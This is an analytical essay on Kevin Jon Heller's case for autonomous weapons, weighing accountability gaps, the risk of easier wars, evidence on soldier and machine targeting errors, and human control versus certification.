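An accountability gap exists when a weapon causes unlawful harm and no human can be held criminally responsible. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create such gaps both for the people who use them and for their commanders. Heller, whose main field is international criminal law, again argues by comparison that a gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists when humans fight.

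Criminal responsibility is easy to assign when the crime is deliberate. A machine cannot have a guilty mind, and a court cannot punish it, but someone who uses one to murder civilians is as guilty as someone who uses a rifle. So is someone who activates the machine knowing that a war crime is virtually certain to follow. Under customary law, a person who is only aware of the risk of a war crime can sometimes be guilty too.

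Critics reply that the programmer, the operator, the officer and the manufacturer could all blame one another. Heller answers that there is no gap in responsibility as long as one of them is guilty. Suppose a machine mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The officer who activated it did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it knew. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

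This example is weaker than Heller suggests. A person can normally be an accomplice only if someone else committed the crime, and here the officer lacked the guilty mind for it. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who knew about a flaw and merely kept quiet may not have had that purpose. *Talisman* was decided on the same difference between knowledge and purpose. A prosecutor would probably need another theory of the programmer's guilt.

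Unforeseen errors are a harder case. Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will inevitably make such errors and that no one would be criminally responsible for them. But he points out that the same is true of human mistakes. A soldier might fire a missile at an ammunition depot with few civilians nearby, and dozens more might arrive while it is in the air. Another might destroy a Red Cross ambulance, sincerely believing it to be a tank. Neither would have committed a war crime, because an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, rules out the guilty mind that the crime requires. The important question is therefore whether machines would make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

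Heller applies the same reasoning to commanders, who are responsible for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of their subordinates. The operators of an autonomous weapon are subordinates, though the weapon itself is not. If an operator commits a war crime with the weapon, the ordinary rules apply to the commander. If nobody has committed a crime, the commander is not liable, just as he would not be for a soldier's honest mistake. Prosecutors do not have to name the culprit, because the Yugoslavia tribunal held in *Orić* that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control. Civilian superiors, such as managers at a defence contractor, can also be liable, although the standard of fault is higher. Heller finds only one gap specific to autonomous weapons, which arises when no one can identify the guilty person and that person belongs to no chain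 of command. He expects this to be very rare.

Bo agrees that human decision-making is limited and that an accountability gap already exists, which she thinks is wider than Heller says. But she does not accept that the gap is inevitable. She argues that armed forces often use the word "mistake" for failures of a whole targeting process, in which everyone involved can believe that someone else was to blame. AI adds further layers to that process.

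Bo also rejects weighing human errors against machine errors. Most armed forces plan to combine people and machines, and systems such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel already propose targets for humans to approve. Programmers' choices shape what such a system recommends, and its recommendations shape what the humans decide, so an error may not come from the human or the machine alone. Courts could then blame the wrong person. In aviation, investigators kept holding pilots responsible as automated systems took over control of aircraft.

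Bo therefore wants lawyers to reconsider the basic elements of a war crime. They would have to settle who carries out an attack when a machine selects the target, and whether failing to supervise the machine can be criminal. She expects the mental element to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk-taking, and causation to depend on what developers and users could foresee.

Heller responds to Bo on comparing humans with machines and on combining them, but not on accountability. Their positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Heller shows that the accountability gap is a weak reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular, while Bo is concerned with how to make the law stricter for everyone. Heller's earlier work even supports her, because his Nuremberg book criticised the honest-belief test for commanders as too lenient. His 2023 article is similarly lenient towards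 honest mistakes, and by that standard machines look no worse than soldiers.

### Whether autonomous weapons make war easier to start

Heller is most persuaded by the objection that if machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die, and democratic governments lose one of their main reasons not to go to war. He considers this almost certainly true as a description and thinks critics have understated it. Voters also dislike killing foreign civilians. Heller cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies with two Western publics, in which support for military action fell as the civilian death toll rose, largely regardless of who the civilians were or how likely the operation was to succeed. If autonomous weapons spared civilians as well as soldiers, they would remove a second restraint on going to war.

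Heller still does not think this justifies a ban. A ban would deliberately expose soldiers to danger in order to discourage their leaders, and it would apply to a country defending itself, such as Ukraine, as much as to an aggressor. The objection also applies to every weapon that protects its user or spares civilians, including most of those developed over the past century. Heller concludes that it is right to make war more humane and "even more right" to end it, but that the more humane war becomes, the harder it will be to end. He is referring to work on humane but endless war by Samuel Moyn, his co-author on Vietnam.

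This objection damages Heller's position more than he allows, because it grows stronger the more he is right about the machines. His test compares soldiers and machines within a given war, but his stated aim is to reduce civilian deaths and unnecessary suffering. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars of the same size three times as common, more civilians would die.

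## The evidence on how soldiers and machines make mistakes

Heller accepts that his position depends on whether autonomous weapons would in fact spare civilians. Under his comparative test, a state need only show that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would in a given combat situation. Heller thinks machines may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but may take decades to pass it in close fighting in dense cities, or may never do so.

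In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller proposed a way to apply the test. For each rule of IHL, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, assess how well machines and soldiers perform them now, and estimate how much each could improve. They could then identify the situations in which one does better than the other.

The article applies this to two scenarios about distinction. In one, an attacker sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, the attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition. In the other, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise that they are not wearing uniforms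 or the sign of an armed group, are not digging defensive positions, and are holding sickles rather than rifles.

American soldiers in Afghanistan faced the sickle scenario and misjudged it. They expected hostility because of the earlier attacks, mistook the sickles for guns, and took the women for men because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four others, all between six and seventeen years old.

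Trabucco and Heller expect machines to do better eventually, because machines do not tire, and being armed does not lead them to assume that others are armed. But they call their analysis impressionistic and say that only the research they propose could settle the question. In his 2023 article, Heller did much of that research for soldiers but little of it for machines.

### The children with toy guns

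Human Rights Watch describes a hypothetical case in which human understanding would save lives. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier could recognise that she was afraid and that the children were playing, while a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

Heller first treats this as a recognition task. If the guns look like toys, the attacker only has to notice that, and machines are good at doing so. If they look real, the mother's words may reveal that the children are playing, and a machine might understand her language when the soldier does not. If she shouts nothing clear, Heller concedes that a human would be better at understanding why she is afraid and seeing that the children are playing, though he thinks a machine might recognise the fear itself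 equally well.

He then asks whether a real soldier would hold his fire. Suppose the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a close friend killed. The fighting around him is hot and loud, and the boys are fifteen. The recruit must read the mother's expression as fear rather than anger, see that the boys are playing, infer from this that they are not taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon before he shoots in self-defence. If he fails at any step, the boys die. Heller cites research in which people often mistook fear for sadness and sadness for anger.

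This is a good answer to anyone who compares machines with an ideal soldier. It does not show that the machine would do better, because Heller has already conceded that machines lack the ability needed in this scene. The exhausted recruit might still get it right some of the time, while a machine that cannot recognise play would get it wrong every time unless it was programmed to hold fire in doubtful cases. Trabucco and Heller suggest letting machines attack only categories of target that are beyond question. That would probably save the boys, but it would also keep the weapon out of much of the urban fighting in which soldiers make their worst mistakes.

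### Laboratory studies

Heller's best-known laboratory evidence concerns race. He writes that the psychologist Joshua Correll's team showed police officers brief images of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones, and that the officers mistakenly shot the Black men far more often. He cites *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, a 2002 study by Correll, Park and colleagues. Players of a simple video game in that study did need less certainty before they shot a Black target, but they were not police officers. *Across the Thin Blue Line*, by Correll, Park and colleagues, reviewed the field in 2007 and found only two experimental papers on racial bias that had tested officers, and the 2002 study was not one of them.

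The 2007 study did test police, comparing officers from Denver and around the country with Denver civilians on a 100-trial version of the game. The civilians set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets than white ones, but the officers did not. The officers were also faster and more accurate overall, but they still showed racial bias in their speed, taking longer to reach the right decision when the target did not fit the stereotype. In *The World Is Not Black and White*, Sadler, Correll and colleagues later found bias against Black targets in the response times of both students and police.

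Correll and colleagues suggest that training explains why the officers' final decisions were unbiased, and their experiment with training students supported this. They also cite work by Plant and Peruche in which officers' errors were racially biased at first but showed no significant bias by the second half of the session.

The mistake therefore affects Heller's broader argument that almost nothing can debias soldiers. He relies on pessimistic reviews by the American and Canadian militaries, and on a simulation in which experienced naval air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees. The police results are a counterexample, since practice seems to have removed one important bias from the decision to shoot, but they come from a calm laboratory. In another experiment that Heller cites, making police officers anxious almost doubled their errors, to the point where they shot nearly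 one in five surrendering suspects. Training may therefore help a good deal in calm conditions but fail when people are afraid.

Heller cites three more studies on other ways of misreading a target. Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a face and then a man holding a gun or a tool. The cadets mistook the tool for a gun more often after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. In another study, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had to decide whether aircraft on a screen were friendly. A misleading clue caused more errors if it came early, because the operators had formed a view before they saw later clues. Witt and Brockmole found that students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands.

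Experiments like these can establish that a bias exists and in which direction, because the researchers hold everything else constant, but they cannot be used to estimate how often soldiers attack the wrong person in battle. The Patriot study is the most relevant of the three, since it tested real operators on something close to their usual task. Witt and Brockmole's study is less relevant because it tested students, and Correll's results are a reason not to assume that trained people behave as students do.

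### Performance records

Heller also cites figures on how accurately soldiers and police shoot. In an Army study of 2,000 soldiers, which he takes from an unpublished manuscript by Chris Jenks and Heather Roff, 25 per cent fell below the lowest qualifying standard of 23 hits out of 40 in a simulation approximating combat. Only 7 per cent shot at the "expert" level, which requires 36 hits. New York police officers who returned fire between 1998 and 2006 hit their target 18 per cent of the time.

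Both figures measure aim rather than judgement. Heller points out in his 2025 reply that aim matters for civilians, because a bullet that misses a combatant may hit someone else. But poor marksmanship is an argument for automated aiming, and a machine can steady the aim while a human still chooses the target.

The third of these figures comes from Norway, where 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is unclear how much lack of sleep contributed. The figure is also an odd argument for machines, because the cadets' failing was obedience. While 41 per cent of the cadets were unwilling to obey, a machine carries out its programmer's orders unless someone has built in a limit.

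Trabucco and Heller have better evidence of misidentification in real combat. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles the Americans lost. They also cite an estimate that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and Heller later cites another estimate of 70 per cent for Afghanistan and Iraq together. These figures are shares of the harm, not error rates. Friendly fire's share of the vehicle losses is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight of the vehicles. To compare soldiers with a machine, one would need to know how many identifications the soldiers made and how many were wrong.

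### Field cases

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Heller cites an analysis that attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The captain had tentatively judged the aircraft hostile and gave too little weight to crew members' suggestions that it was civilian.

American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing dozens of civilians. They had assumed it was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby base had similar ones, although arches are common in the region. In Kabul in 2021, a drone strike on a car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had been expecting a suicide attack there from a car of the same make and model. The Air Force general who investigated the strike cited confirmation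 bias.

These cases show that the biases found in laboratories can kill people in war. But they are failures that investigators explained afterwards, so they don't show how common such failures are. They also fit Heller's argument less well than the exhausted recruit does. Unlike infantrymen surprised in a street, the planners of the Kunduz and Kabul attacks began with a false belief about a building or a car. An autonomous weapon given the same false target description would have attacked the same building or car. A machine could have helped only if its designers had made it able to test that description, for example by checking how many other buildings in the area had arches.

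### The evidence on machines

In 2023 Heller cited two figures of about 95 per cent to support the claim that machines recognise objects well. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced both to company material unrelated to combat. One came from Malong Technologies, and the other from a promotional video for PatScan, which detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

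Even if the 95 per cent figure is genuine, it means little unless we know how many people are armed. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and 100 people in a town of 10,000 carry weapons. It would correctly flag 95 of them but also flag 495 unarmed people, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. Overlooking the share of people who are armed is an example of base-rate neglect, which Heller describes as a human weakness.

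More recent evidence shows how armed forces use such systems, but not how accurate they are. Bo cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 on the use of Lavender in Gaza, in which one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. Systems of this kind infer who is a combatant from patterns of behaviour, such as frequent changes of phone number. Schwarz and Renic describe the American Project Maven, in which an officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* again drew attention to the risks to civilians from Israel's automated tools in Gaza, only some of which use AI.

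Drew Cukor, the officer who led Project Maven, had insisted that humans make the final targeting decisions. Inside Story's review of Katrina Manson's book about the project says that by 2026 this condition looks "almost quaint". JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects drones and other aerial threats and automatically aims firearms at them. Bullfrog fits Heller's prediction that machines will prove themselves first against other machines, where distinction is easy, whereas Lavender is closer to what his critics fear.

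None of this provides the comparison that Trabucco and Heller asked for in 2022. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still describes the effects of AI on combat systems and military decisions as understudied. The evidence on machine mistakes has become more realistic since 2023, but it remains much more limited than the evidence on human mistakes.

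### Control or certification

Most critics want meaningful human control over any autonomous weapon. Heller takes his account of such control from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns on the issue. Under that account, a human must be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have enough time to deliberate about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

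Heller objects that this requires as much of the controller as of a soldier in combat, and that working with a machine adds problems of its own. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much. Studies have found it in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals. Warnings do not prevent it, and it grows as the machine becomes more reliable. The opposite failing is undertrust, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* ignored information from their own combat system that the airliner was climbing, not descending. Nobody can watch a screen closely for hours, and people make errors when they must suddenly switch from idle monitoring to a hard decision. Fast weapons and swarms of drones will make these problems worse.

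Heller's alternative is meaningful human certification, a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before the weapon is used, humans select a target, or a class of targets, that IHL allows them to attack, and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission. Heller adds his comparative standard, which requires that the weapon be able to do this at least as well as soldiers.

Heller prefers certification because of when it happens. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and most of the biases in his article come from the fast kind. Soldiers and controllers in battle have to think fast, while the people who program and activate a weapon usually have time, rest and quiet, and can study how it performed before. Heller accepts that they will still make mistakes, but expects fewer.

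Heller is probably right that people decide better in advance, other things being equal, but they also know less then. The people who certify a weapon cannot see civilians who enter the area later. Kunduz and Kabul also show the danger of relying on early judgments, because the attackers there failed to correct a fatal assumption made earlier. A state could both certify a weapon beforehand and give an operator the means to stop it, which would sometimes help even if the operator were often too slow.

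### The critics' objections and Heller's replies

In his May 2025 reply, which appears to be his most recent publication on military AI, Heller answers his critics on both the evidence and the law.

Bo doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors, because armed forces keep so much secret and there are no clear benchmarks for human targeting. States also have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but replies that psychologists have still studied how soldiers decide, that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, and that Bo gives no reason to question the studies he cites.

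The reply is not enough, because the studies show that soldiers make mistakes, which Bo accepts, but not how often they make them in a given kind of fighting, which the test requires. Heller would do better to rely on his own burden of proof. If the state must show that its weapon is at least as good as soldiers, a state without a benchmark has not met that burden and may not use the weapon. Bo's objection would then mean that few weapons meant for use among civilians could pass the test at present, but it would not refute the test.

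Both replies to Heller also include objections about data quality. Schwarz and Renic point out that developers often train and test autonomous systems on small, synthetic or unsuitable samples. Bo notes that facial recognition software has identified men and lighter-skinned people more accurately than others, and that militaries do not always train their systems on examples of what they must not attack. Heller answers that humans are biased too, and that researchers have reduced bias in civilian AI systems, whereas soldiers in combat are almost impossible to debias.

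He is right that a biased machine may still be better than a biased soldier. But Correll's results for police officers weaken the contrast, since their training seems to have worked. Bias also spreads differently in machines, because a flaw in a model affects every weapon that runs it until someone notices, while a soldier's prejudice affects only that soldier's decisions and perhaps a unit's. But sharing a model also makes the flaw easier to correct once it is found.

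Bo argues that an accuracy rate from tests on one set of data may not hold in new circumstances, which war constantly produces. Heller replies that the same is true of training soldiers. A machine can go through far more exercises than a person, and its trainers do not have to reproduce the fear of death, which no exercise for soldiers can do.

The point about fear is strong, but the point about numbers is weaker, because a million simulated battles are of little use if they all leave out what the enemy will do. Schwarz and Renic cite research showing that camouflage, deliberate tampering with data, or conditions only slightly different from those in training can cause a system to make errors. Testing matters more to Heller than to most of his opponents, because certification depends on it. If test results do not predict behaviour in battle, it will not help certifiers much to work calmly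 and without time pressure.

Heller also says that his position, unlike his critics', is falsifiable. The test is, since a particular weapon can fail it in a particular situation. But his prediction that machines will "one day" comply better than soldiers is much less so, because he sets no date by which it should come true.

In response to Bo's point about combining humans and machines, Heller grants that such teams need study. But he notes that some states will simply replace soldiers with machines, and cites Ukrainian drones that fly themselves to a target after locking on to it. He says it is an empirical question whether a system like Lavender improves human decisions or distorts them. He argues that automation bias does harm only when the machine's recommendation is wrong, and that when it is right, the problem is a human who distrusts it. He concludes that humans should be in the loop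 if the weapons cannot be trusted, but not otherwise.

This makes trust sound like a single property of a machine, but a system may be right about nineteen targets and wrong about the twentieth, and the human is there to catch that error. Heller's evidence suggests that the human usually will not, especially after nineteen correct recommendations and with 45 seconds for each, so putting a human in the loop is a poor remedy for a machine that cannot be trusted. His evidence implies that states should test the human and machine together, under their real workload and time limits, against soldiers working without the machine and, where one exists, against the machine working alone. Heller's comparative test could easily include this, but he has not yet extended it that way.
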